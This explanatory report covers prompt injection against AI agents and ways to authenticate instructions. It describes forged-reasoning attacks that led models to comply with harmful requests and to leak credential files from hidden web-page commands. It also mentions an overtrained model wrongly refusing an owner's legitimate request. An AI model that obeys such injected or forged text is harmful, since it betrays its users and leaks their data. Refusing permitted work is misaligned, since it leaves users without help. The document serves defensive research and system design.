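Ye and colleagues instead took 250 1,024-token passages of non-conversational text and placed each one inside the tags of each of the five roles, which gave them about 1,250 sequences per model. Because the same words appeared under every role, the probe couldn't identify the role from subject, vocabulary or tone. It could only detect how a tag changed the hidden states of the words inside it. They excluded the hidden states of the tags themselves and added random filler so that a passage's position in the sequence wouldn't reveal its role.

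They then checked that the probes could identify roles in neutral passages held back from training and in real, correctly tagged conversations. The second check mattered because the probes' training data contained no conversations.

### Style against tags

The first experiment used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when Ye and colleagues removed every tag, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. Inside user tags, the reasoning had a Userness (probability of being user text) of only 2%.

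A probe that had learned only the effect of tags therefore responded to text that had no tag or the wrong one. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

They repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 real conversations. For each model, they measured the users' text once inside user tags and once inside tool tags, where an instruction hidden in an invoice would appear.

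| Model | Userness inside user tags | Userness inside tool tags | Toolness inside tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tags alone determined which speaker the model perceives, Userness inside tool tags would be close to zero.

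At least in gpt-oss-20b, whether the model perceived text as system text depended heavily on the text's position. Untagged text at the start of a sequence registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens later scored only about 5% on the same measure. Even when the system prompt came first, its score fell quickly with each token. The later lines of long standing instructions may therefore have less authority for the model than the opening lines.

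### From confusion to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could exploit this confusion. Their attack adds text that imitates a model's working notes and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. They tried it on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, using a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the forged notes and an average of 60% with them. Compliance with the forged notes exceeded 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models.

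In a second test, an agent had to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send out a file of credentials. The command alone worked on gpt-oss-20b in 26% of attempts and on the other models in no more than 2%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The forgeries seem to have worked more because of their style than because of their arguments. When Ye and colleagues had another language model rewrite the forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove the style of a model's notes, average success on the harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument made little difference as long as the style remained. Forgeries that justified an answer with something irrelevant, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

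The probe's readings followed the same pattern. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged notes scored 79% as reasoning, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%. After the rewriting, the forged notes scored 29%. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by this score and found a success rate of 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

#### A thousand attempts to leak a file

Most prompt injections contain no forged reasoning, so Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary injections, which place a command in a web page. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways. In some versions they wrote that the command came from the user, in some they imitated the formats of other chat systems, and in some they said nothing about the source. They ran 1,000 attempts, all on gpt-oss-20b, and measured the command's Userness each time.

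The agent leaked the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest. The request was identical throughout, so the agent's familiarity with requests for credentials can't easily explain the difference. Versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but 100% of the top 5% by Userness.

These claims might have worked for some reason unrelated to Userness, so Ye and colleagues also compared attempts that claimed the same role. Their regression implies that, within each role, a 20-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of a leak by about 3.3.

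The experiments show that role confusion predicts whether an attack succeeds, and that changing the style of the forged reasoning changes both the confusion and the success rate. They are less conclusive about whether the confusion causes the model to comply, because rewriting a text can affect a model in several ways. A more direct test would alter the hidden states without changing the words. The probe is also limited because its probabilities must add up to 100%, so a strong user signal can hide a tool signal that is still present elsewhere in the hidden state.

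The probes covered four models with up to about 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues attacked the GPT-5 models but couldn't probe them because OpenAI doesn't release their weights. The researchers expect developers to train newer models to recognise forged reasoning, so the success rates will go out of date.

However, training against one attack at a time can make a model too distrustful. A model that learns to distrust anything resembling reasoning may distrust its own. If it learns to distrust every upload, it may refuse when the joinery owner wants a file sent to her accountant. Ye and colleagues argue that a model which reliably recognised roles could distrust the web page and still obey the owner.

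### Building the role into the network

Since the model's training and its input both leave room for confusion, some researchers have changed the network. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the embedding through a series of layers. Ordinary tags mark the role only with special tokens at the boundaries, so the model has to carry that information to the words in between. Segment embeddings mark every token directly. The model learns a vector for each privilege level and adds it to the embedding of every token at that level.

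Kariyappa and Suh, who work at Nvidia, suspected that this signal weakens as the text passes through the layers. Their method, called augmented intermediate representations, adds the signal again at every layer:

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *S*ⱼ[*k*ᵢ]

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the representation of token *i* at layer *j*, and *k*ᵢ is the token's privilege level. *S*ⱼ is a small table that the model learns for layer *j*, with one vector per privilege level. Software sets *k*ᵢ according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't change it by choosing different words. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the tables add about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005%.

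One study compared boundary tokens, segment embeddings and a new method on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, giving each version the same training. The strongest attacks used the model's own weights to search for text that would make it obey. Against these attacks, the new method reduced the success rate by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with the earlier methods, with little loss in the quality of normal answers.

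The improvement is more credible because it was tested against attacks that exploit the model's weights, which are a demanding test. But a ninefold reduction could mean a fall from 90% to 10% or from 9% to 1%, and these are very different risks for a firm whose agent makes payments. The attackers also had the simple goal of making the model print a fixed word in reply to a single request, while an agent that reads fifty emails in a morning gives an attacker many more chances.

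Ye and colleagues' results fit Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion. In the models they probed, style had more influence than tags on the perceived role from the early layers onward. They did not probe a model with a privilege signal at every layer, but they suggest using probes to test whether such defences separate the roles or only teach the model to recognise more attacks.

Other designs change the representations differently. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues (2025), rotates the embeddings of all data tokens so that the same word has different representations in an instruction and in a document. DRIP, by Liu and colleagues (November 2025), learns to weaken the command-like meaning of words in data while keeping their content. It also reinforces the genuine instruction while the model writes its answer.

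The joinery firm can't add any of these to a model it reaches over the internet, because the provider would have to build the change in and train the model with it. Kariyappa and Suh also put system and user instructions on the same level, so their version separates orders from data but doesn't help when the owner's order conflicts with the firm's standing instructions.

### The role tag as a credential

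A role tag does part of what a credential should do. If the software handles special tokens correctly, outsiders can't insert a tag, and the tag reliably records the channel through which the text arrived. Ordinary programs can use that record with certainty. For example, the runtime can identify an invoice as tool output regardless of what is written in it.

The model's use of the tag is less certain. A tool tag is only one influence on how the model responds to the command inside it, and a change in the command's wording can outweigh the tag. By contrast, the bank's signature check gives a yes or no that persuasive wording in the payment order can't change. Even after seeing its agent ignore a hundred hidden commands, the firm may not know how the agent will respond to the next one.

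Even if a model followed tags perfectly, they would reveal very little about the sender. The owner, the bookkeeper and a thief who has taken over the owner's account all write in the user role. If the owner pastes a supplier's email into the chat, the supplier's words also arrive inside user tags, unless the runtime marks them as quoted text. A developer who puts incoming mail into user messages for convenience mislabels every email in the same way.

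A secret tag or a signature could give better evidence of where an instruction came from, but the runtime would still have to supply the owner's identity and permissions.

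## How instructions can be signed and checked

A thief who takes over the joinery owner's messaging account can give her agent orders because the runtime relies on the messaging app to identify her. Her phone could instead sign every order with a private key that the app never receives. The runtime would then reject the thief's orders unless he also had the key.

### The fields of a signed order

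A signed order to pay the timber supplier might look like this:

```
{
  "from":   "owner@joinery.example",
  "to":     "payment-agent@joinery.example",
  "text":   "Pay invoice 118 if the total matches our order.",
  "action": "pay_invoice",
  "limits": { "invoice": 118, "payee": "timber-supplier",
              "max_usd": 1840, "payments": 1 },
  "seq":    57,
  "nonce":  "c41e7a90d2b85f3617fe08a4b96d53c2",
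  "exp":    1796121000
}
signature = Sign(owner's private key, all eight fields)
```

The runtime looks up the sender's public key and uses it to verify the signature. It also checks that the instruction is meant for this agent, has not been received before and has not expired. The runtime passes the text to the model but keeps the action and the limits. It then compares these with any payment call the model produces.

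The table shows what can happen if the firm leaves out one part and keeps the rest.

| Part left out | Attack that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| `from` | The bookkeeper signs a $6,000 order with her own key and sends it under the owner's name. A runtime that accepts any key on its list applies the owner's limits. |
| `to` | Someone copies the order to another agent that trusts the owner's key, such as one at her second business, and both agents pay. |
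| `text` | Someone deletes the condition about the total, and the agent pays a bill it should have queried. |
| `action` and `limits` | Hidden text in the invoice leads the model to pay a different account, and the runtime has no signed limits to compare with the call. |
| `seq` | Someone holds back the order, lets a later "stop paying the timber supplier" through, and then delivers the older order. |
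| `nonce` | If the runtime accepts orders out of sequence, someone sends this one again and the agent pays invoice 118 twice. |
| `exp` | Someone blocks the owner's last order before a holiday and delivers it two weeks later, after she has paid the bill by hand. |
| Signature | Anyone who can reach the agent can write the other eight fields. |

The runtime has to verify exactly the bytes that the phone signed, but software along the way may reorder fields or change the spacing. Both sides therefore first convert the order to a fixed layout, called a canonical form. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, does this by sorting the fields and removing spaces. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), which covers tampering between an agent and its model provider, proposes signing the parts of a reply that determine which tools run, but not the prose. That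 would leave the joinery firm's condition about the total unsigned, because it is in the prose.

In the aiAuthZ design, the signature covers five fields: the user, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. It doesn't cover an action or limits. Instead, a tool call must refer to the latest verified message and arrive within a limited time after it. A supplier's email therefore can't start a payment at night, when nobody has given an order. But if the model reads a hidden instruction soon after a genuine order, the resulting call could still pass as part of that order.

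### Replay

If someone resends the order for invoice 118 before it expires, the runtime can tell that it has already paid only by checking its record of earlier orders. The runtime doesn't need the nonce if each order has a sequence number that must always increase. The nonce helps when the owner signs orders on both a phone and a laptop, which would have trouble sharing one counter, or when messages may legitimately arrive out of order.

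A runtime that keeps its record of used nonces only in memory loses that record when it restarts. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a design for confining coding agents in which the checking program avoids this by saving each nonce to disk before it accepts a request. The program also refuses requests signed before it started and, by default, those more than 30 seconds old. This short window works better for programs on one machine than for an owner whose phone may be out of range for an hour.

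Two copies of an order can also arrive at almost the same moment. If the runtime looks up the nonce for both before recording it for either, both will pass. The aiAuthZ design avoids this by looking up and recording the nonce in one operation that can't be divided.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested replay directly by presenting 452 permission tokens a second time, immediately after their first use. The system rejected all of them. The test took place within one running process, so the result doesn't cover restarts or replay in another session.

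A nonce also can't prevent every double payment. If the owner taps "send" twice and her phone signs two orders, each order has its own nonce. The model may also produce two payment calls from one order. The example order therefore allows only one payment, and the runtime has to enforce that limit by invoice number as well as by message.

### Secret words and tags inside the model

Some researchers have relied on the model to recognise genuine instructions. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaced sensitive words in an authorised user's messages with a secret string. A version of GPT-4 encoded "delete this file" as "toeowx this file". A second model then produced a working deletion command for "toeowx" and an invalid one for plain "delete".

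Suo tested two versions of the second model, one based on GPT-4 and one on the smaller ChatGLM-6B. Attackers' requests to delete something never succeeded against either version, whether they were direct, reworded, implied or in another language. The GPT-4 version carried out every signed request, while the ChatGLM-6B version carried out 87% of the direct ones and 73% of those in other languages.

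The attackers in this test used only ordinary words, and Suo didn't try one who knew the scheme, had seen the secret string or asked the model to reveal it. Despite the method's name, "toeowx" works more like a password than a signature. It doesn't depend on the rest of the message, so anyone who learns it can use it to delete any file. The encoder must also receive only the user's own words. If the joinery owner pasted in an email that said "delete all invoices", the encoder might sign that command on behalf of the email's author.

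*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses secret tags that change with every request. Its software generates five tags with a message authentication code (MAC). Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text in the prompt, and the other three mark the model's reasoning, authorised answer and unauthorised answer. If the model responds to an injected instruction, it is supposed to put that response in the unauthorised section, which the software discards.

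Wang and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who knew its design, added false tags and told the model to put the injected answer in the authorised section. These attackers never succeeded against GPT-3.5 but succeeded 26% to 34% of the time against Llama 3 8B in a test with 100 user requests for each of three kinds of injection. They failed against both models in a separate benchmark of 510 harmful tool calls. The defence also made ordinary answers somewhat worse. The average score, judged by GPT-3.5 on a ten-point scale, fell by 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and 1.6 for Llama 3.

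The method remained unsafe with newer models. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that told the model to copy the injected answer into the authorised section even if it detected an injection. The strongest version succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-5-Chat and 49% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on question-answering tasks. The attacker didn't have to guess the secret tag, because the model had it in its prompt and wrote it out. As with role tags, the model tends to respect the boundary, but the right wording can overcome that tendency.

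*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry proposal, puts hashes in the tags around each piece of text. Software can reject text that doesn't match its hash, but the proposal also relies on the model to distrust outside content. In one example, a batch of emails containing an injection has its own hash. The hash can show that the emails haven't changed since the software tagged them, but not that the model should follow the instructions in them. The proposal includes no test results.

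### Permission checks outside the model

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) leaves the final decision on each tool call to ordinary code. The user's device attaches a block of current permissions to each prompt, and the server checks every tool call against them before running it. The permissions can depend on circumstances, such as whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes. In one example, a recipe website contains a hidden instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. The server lets the agent read the page but blocks the email.

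Chan presents worked examples but no experiment, so there is no success rate to compare with the others and no test against attackers who knew the scheme. Chan acknowledges that the scheme doesn't stop harmful actions that fall within the permissions. The permissions themselves also need better protection, because the server checks that a public key in the block matches a private key it holds, but anyone can copy a public key. A secure version would need a signature over the permissions, with a nonce and an expiry time to stop an attacker from attaching an old block to a new prompt.

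*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies signatures to every call between agents, tools and data sources. The caller signs the arguments together with an identifier for the policy that governs the call. Code beside the tool then verifies the signature, checks that nobody has substituted another policy and decides whether the policy allows the call. If both the company and the tool's owner have policies, the call must satisfy both.

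Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system stopped every attack in 174 test cases without blocking a legitimate call. The cases repeat 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across different software frameworks and configurations. If all 174 were independent random samples of real attacks, this result would put the true failure rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. With 18 independent samples, the limit would be about 15%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who studies the policy to find a harmful action it permits, and the listed patterns don't include such an attacker.

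Rajagopalan and Rao classify ten of the eleven attack patterns as stopped by policy rules and one, session fixation, as stopped by cryptography. In session fixation, an attacker gets a victim to use a session identifier the attacker already knows. In their reconstruction of an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, the policy denied access to file paths containing "credential", so a password file whose path lacked that word would need another rule.

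Agents also write instructions for themselves, for example when they turn "analyse quarterly sales" into "search the report for revenue". *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that signs these intermediate instructions too. Each one includes the original request and the signature of the instruction it came from, and its policy can be no broader than that instruction's. To prevent replay, the software rejects calls with an old sequence number, an old timestamp or the wrong session.

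This second system also detected 100% of attacks, across six categories. The paper describes one representative attack for each category and gives no number of cases, so the percentage is little indication of how thoroughly the system was tested. To catch reworded attacks, the system relies partly on a language model that scores how far an instruction has drifted from the original request. Rajagopalan and Rao classify this layer as advisory. They also warn that a bad policy will produce bad decisions and that an agent can still misuse permissions it legitimately has.

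In this design, the agent's key signs even the original request, so the signature proves only that the agent recorded the request. The firm would still depend on the user's login to know who made it. A signature from the owner's phone would provide evidence of who made the request.

### A chain of signed steps

Weng and colleagues have a person sign a whole procedure before the agent starts. Their system, Neural Cryptographic Services, is for companies and governments whose work follows known steps. Each step has a template that specifies a tool and fixes or limits its arguments. For the timber invoice, the templates might be:

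1. *T*₁ records the owner's request in words.
2. *T*₂ allows the agent to read invoice 118.
3. *T*₃ allows one payment of up to $1,840 to the timber supplier's listed account.
4. *T*₄ allows an email to the bookkeeper with the receipt.

The software links the steps with a hash function *H*, starting from the last one. The sign ‖ means that it joins two pieces of data:

*B*₄ = *T*₄ ‖ 0

*B*₃ = *T*₃ ‖ *H*(*B*₄)

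*B*₂ = *T*₂ ‖ *H*(*B*₃)

*B*₁ = *T*₁ ‖ *H*(*B*₂)

*σ* = Sign(private key, *H*(*B*₁) ‖ 4)

When the agent starts work, the checking software verifies the signature *σ* once. At each block, it then checks the hash, releases the block's template, and allows a tool call only if the arguments satisfy that template. If an attacker raises the limit in *T*₃, the hash of *B*₃ no longer matches the value in *B*₂. The attacker could change *B*₂ as well, but then *B*₁ would have to change, and the owner's signature would no longer match. Weng and colleagues also tried a version that checked only the signature at the start, and it accepted steps that they had reordered, edited or added.

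#### What the theorem covers

Let *L* be the set of tool calls that satisfy at least one released template. Weng and colleagues prove that for any tool call *a* and any attacker with realistic computing power,

Pr[the software allows *a*, and *a* is not in *L*] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is a security parameter, such as the length of the hash, and negl(λ) is a quantity that becomes negligible as λ grows.

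The proof covers each of the attacker's options. He has to forge a signature to introduce his own procedure, and find two inputs with the same hash to change, insert or delete a step. If he instead puts an instruction in the invoice, he may get the model to propose a call, but he cannot release a template that permits it.

The proof assumes that attackers cannot feasibly forge signatures or find matching hashes. Weng and colleagues also assume that staff keep their signing keys safe, that the cryptographic hardware is trustworthy, and that all untrusted text stays outside the signed blocks. In practice, the checking code must also be correct, and the agent must be able to reach the tools only through that code.

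The theorem doesn't restrict the model's choices within the templates. If *T*₃ allowed payments of up to $10,000 to any listed supplier, a hidden instruction could lead the model to send $9,000 to the wrong one. The theorem would still hold, because the payment would be in *L*. The theorem also doesn't cover what the model writes, so the receipt email could contain false information.

Replay is another gap. The signed data is one hash and the number of steps, with no separate field for a nonce, a recipient or an expiry time. Unless the templates or the surrounding software add these, someone could resubmit the same four steps next week and make the firm pay again. The theorem doesn't rule this out because every call in the second run satisfies a signed template.

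#### Results in simulated workplaces

Weng and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used.

| Model | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Tasks completed when nobody attacked, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4%, 0% | 83.3%, 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4%, 8.3% | 50.0%, 44.4% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0%, 0% | 69.4%, 75.0% |
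| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4%, 0% | 58.3%, 58.3% |

The remaining 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini came from an attack that succeeded if the agent's answer mentioned a certain hotel. The agent made no forbidden tool call, but the result confirms that the system doesn't control what the model writes.

In another test with 85 cases, the injected text asked for the correct tool with the wrong details, such as a bill payment of $500 instead of $85. Without protection, the attack succeeded every time on GPT-4o-mini and 52% of the time on DeepSeek-Chat, but it never succeeded with the signed steps. Those steps already contained the correct details, so software working as designed would refuse any others. However, a real owner may not know every detail when she signs.

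Weng and colleagues also used an automated search for strings that would make a model obey. Without protection, these strings raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 3% to 84%. With protection, the rate was 0%, although the model still tried to call the attacker's tool in 76% of cases. Because the search was designed to defeat the model, these tests don't measure how often an attacker who knew the templates would find a harmful action within them.

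A rival system called Progent enforces access rules without signed steps. With the model Kimi 2.6, Progent and the signed steps both stopped every attack in all four AgentDojo workplaces. This suggests the narrow permissions provided most of the protection. The signature adds evidence of who approved the permissions and prevents anyone from changing them afterwards. Progent let some attacks through with DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, which Weng and colleagues attribute to vague rules written by those models.

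The cryptography took less than 1.2 milliseconds for a whole procedure. Under attack, however, tasks took about 18 times as long because the agent had to replan whenever the software stopped it. On 30 simulated office tasks without attacks, the agent fully completed four with the system and five without it. When the researchers planted malicious files, it completed four with the system and one without it.

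### From a sentence to a payment

The instruction "Pay invoice 118" contains no account number or amount, so the model has to fill them in after the owner has signed. Vaguer requests leave more for the model to decide. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which doesn't set a budget, rule out non-refundable tickets or specify who may see the traveller's identity documents.

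*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, proposes the rule that information an agent finds may fill in a detail of the user's request but may not add another operation. If the user asks the agent to add a hotel's address to her calendar, it may take the address from the booking confirmation. If she tells it to "do what Ella tells you", it may not transfer money to Ella on that basis alone, but it may if the user has explicitly authorised a transfer to Ella up to a stated amount.

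This rule would stop an invoice from making the agent forward the owner's mail, but it would not stop a forged invoice from supplying a thief's account number for a payment the owner did order. The signed limits should also specify where the account number must come from. In the example order, `payee` refers to an entry in the firm's supplier list, so the runtime can ignore the account number on the invoice.

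Even a precise request can be difficult to turn into a permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of transferring a quarter of the user's balance at one bank to another. The permission can't specify a fixed amount, because the balance may change before the transfer. The paper proposes treating the task itself as permission for exactly the operations it requires, with no permission remaining afterwards. The user then doesn't have to approve separate scopes, but software still has to work out which operations the request requires. Surapani and colleagues rank this translation among the most difficult problems in the field. The design in *Names Are Not Objects* avoids this step. Each signed request includes a plain-language explanation for human reviewers, but the checking program never uses it to decide what to allow.

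Fixed templates reduce interpretation. The joinery firm could write a template for paying a listed supplier, and the owner would add only the invoice number and the maximum amount. Ordinary code can check such an order completely, but small differences in the matching rules still matter. Weng and colleagues require account numbers to match character by character, while invoice lines may arrive in any order as long as each line appears the same number of times. If the software ignored duplicates, a bill for two identical deliveries could pass as a bill for one.

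Templates make agents less flexible, as Surapani and colleagues note. A template for listed suppliers doesn't cover a new supplier, or an agreement to pay 30% now and the rest on delivery. The owner has to handle these cases herself or create another template. If this happens every week, she may broaden the template until it offers little protection. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, from their system because nobody can write out their steps in advance.

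### Keeping and losing the key

The agent must not have access to the owner's signing key. If the key is on the computer where the agent runs commands, a hidden instruction might lead the agent to sign its own orders. The key is safer in a security chip in the owner's phone that signs only after a fingerprint check. Weng and colleagues similarly keep keys inside a cryptographic server and never pass them to the language model.

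The aiAuthZ design uses a message authentication code (MAC), which is created and checked with the same key, so an intruder who obtains the checker's keys can forge instructions in anyone's name. With public-key signatures, the checker holds only public keys, which can't sign instructions. But an intruder who can edit the list of public keys can add his own under the owner's name, so the firm has to protect that list.

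*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao) describes a system that issues a temporary key pair each time a user logs in. The keys expire with the session, and an administrator can revoke them earlier. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but an attacker who logs in as the user will still receive valid keys.

If the phone holding the owner's signing key is destroyed, she can no longer sign orders, though nobody else can sign them in her name either. She needs a way to recover access that she set up beforehand, such as a second registered key on a security device in the office safe.

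If a thief has the phone and can unlock it, the firm has to revoke the key at once. It can't rely on the signing time stated in later orders, because the thief can enter any time he likes. The runtime should refuse every order under the old key that arrives after the revocation, even if the owner signed it before the theft. She can sign those orders again with her new key. The firm also has to find any procedures she signed in advance that haven't run yet. It should keep the old public key on file, marked as invalid for new orders, because it will need that key to verify last month's orders if a supplier disputes a payment.

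## How a person confirms a particular action

A bank or a runtime can pause before a risky action and ask the owner to confirm it with something the session doesn't contain, such as her fingerprint or a second phone. This can stop an intruder who already controls the session.

Suppose the joinery firm's bank requires confirmation for payments over $3,000, and a thief with a copy of the agent's token orders a transfer of $6,000. The token is valid and the amount is below the agent's $10,000 ceiling, but the bank holds the payment and sends a request to the owner's phone. The thief can't answer it, and the owner learns that somebody is trying to spend her money. The thief can still read the account and make payments of up to $3,000.

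The bank has to run this check itself, because a thief who uses the token directly bypasses the firm's runtime. A check in the runtime helps against an impostor in the chat or a misleading invoice. Whoever runs the check should also require confirmation before anyone raises the threshold or registers a new phone. In OpenClaw, an intruder with the owner's gateway token could turn off the approval prompt.

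Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide at each tool call whether the agent has authority to act, when the system knows the exact operation and target, rather than once when the agent starts. A person can't confirm every call, so software has to make most of these decisions and leave a few to the owner.

### A passkey confirmation

A passkey is a key pair that belongs to one website. The owner's phone, computer or password manager keeps the private key, and the site stores the public key when she registers. A confirmation then works as follows:

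1. The bank holds the payment and sends the browser a challenge, which is a fresh random value.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the owner's device, together with the address of the site that asked.
3. The device asks for her fingerprint, face or PIN and checks it locally.
4. The device signs data that covers the challenge, the site's address and a record of whether it verified the person or only registered a touch.
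5. The bank verifies the signature and checks each of these items.

A fake banking site can't collect a usable signature, because the signed data would contain the wrong address. A signature from last week fails because it covers an old challenge. The stolen token doesn't help the thief either, because it contains no part of the private key.

### A request to a second device

A passkey confirmation normally needs the owner at a browser, but an agent may reach a risky step while she is driving to a customer. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this situation is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which the program that needs approval and the person who gives it can be in different places:

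1. The runtime sends a request directly to the bank's authorization server. It identifies the owner, lists the scopes it wants and can add a short "binding message", such as "Invoice 118, code 7K4".
2. The server authenticates the runtime and returns a request number with an expiry time.
3. The server notifies the owner's registered phone.
4. She unlocks the phone, reads the request and approves or refuses it.
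5. If she approves, the runtime collects a token by asking the server at intervals or waiting for a notice. The server can also send the token without being asked again.

The binding message lets a person who starts a payment at her desk check that the same code appears there and on her phone. When she is away, she has no second screen to compare, and the message is only text that the runtime supplied.

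Someone who controls the runtime can also send the owner unexpected requests, perhaps twenty in a row at night, until she taps "approve" to stop them. CIBA optionally defends against this with a secret code that the owner gives the runtime and the server checks before contacting her phone. This works poorly for an unattended agent because the agent would have to store the code.

### Confirming presence and confirming content

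A plain passkey signature shows that the owner was present, but it doesn't cover the payment. If she wants to pay the timber supplier $1,840, an intruder in her browser session can replace the order with $6,000 to his own account. She gives her fingerprint when the bank asks for it, and the bank attaches her genuine signature to the wrong payment. A CIBA approval has the same weakness if the token it produces has the scope `invoices:pay`, which allows payment of any invoice.

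Transaction binding prevents the substitution by making the payment part of what she signs:

*a* = Sign(private key, *H*(payee ‖ amount ‖ currency ‖ nonce ‖ expiry time))

The bank checks the signature against the order it is about to carry out, so the check fails if the payee or amount has changed, and the nonce limits the approval to one use. The glossary of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls this "dynamic linking" and describes it as a core requirement of Strong Customer Authentication, the European rule for confirming electronic payments.

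The owner must also see the details her device signs. An ordinary passkey prompt shows the site's name but not the amount. The World Wide Web Consortium's Secure Payment Confirmation adds a dialog in which the browser shows the payee and the amount, then includes both in the signed data. A web page can't alter that dialog, although it supplies the payee's name.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

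The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies transaction binding to purchases by agents. Google published it in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, standardisation will continue in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so the other parties have to treat every agent as a possible attacker. For this reason, the agent does the shopping, but a separate "trusted surface" shows the owner the purchase and obtains their consent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows language models in the merchant's and the payment companies' systems but forbids them in the trusted surface. The trusted surface could be a wallet app or a fixed part of the agent's own application.

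If the joinery firm's agent bought a $199 sander while the owner was available, the purchase would go through these steps:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the sander and its price.
2. The agent chooses a card from the owner's credential provider, such as a digital wallet.
3. The agent drafts two mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. The Checkout Mandate covers what she is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers how much she will pay and to whom.
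4. The trusted surface displays them, checks her fingerprint and has both signed.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
7. The shop's payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

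Following the format in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the part that authorises the payment might look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "(hash of the shop's signed checkout)",
  "payee": { "id": "tool-shop", "name": "Tool Shop" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 19900, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card-1", "type": "card" }
}
```

The amount is in cents. The Checkout Mandate contains the same hash as `transaction_id`, so a thief can't attach the approval for the sander to another cart.

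AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes one arrangement in which the owner signs the mandates with her own key and holds a credential from an issuer the shop trusts, and another in which the company that supplies the agent signs them with its own key. The second is simpler because the owner needs no credential in advance, but the shop has only the supplier's word that she approved anything.

#### When the owner is away

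If the owner wants the agent to buy the sander whenever its price falls below $200, she signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished purchase. AP2's sample open Payment Mandate sets a maximum of $200, names one permitted payee, contains the agent's public key and expires after an hour. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact checkout with its own key and presents both the open and closed mandates. The credential provider and the shop check the purchase against the limits in ordinary code, and they must refuse it if they don't recognise one of the limits. A shop that can't tell whether an offer fits the limits can ask the owner to approve it directly.

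Other limits set how often the agent may buy and how much it may spend in total. As with a macaroon, the verifier has to keep the running total itself.

A hostile agent might try to close the same open mandate at two different shops. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to sign overlapping purchases until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one, and developers should keep those receipts out of the language model's control. Credential providers and payment processors may also refuse overlapping mandates but aren't required to. A careful bank would refuse them anyway, because an attacker who controls the agent's software won't follow rules meant for the agent.

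### Tests of replay and mix-ups

Agents retry requests after a timeout and often run several purchases in parallel, so they can use the wrong approval even when nobody has stolen one. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) simulated these conditions for the first version of AP2. They compared two verifiers. The first checked only signatures and expiry times. The second also recorded each mandate's nonce on first use and checked a signed hash of the task, agent, merchant and scope against the request it had received.

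| Checks beyond signature and expiry | Same purchase submitted again | Mandate redirected to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Single use | Blocked | Accepted |
| Matching context | Accepted | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

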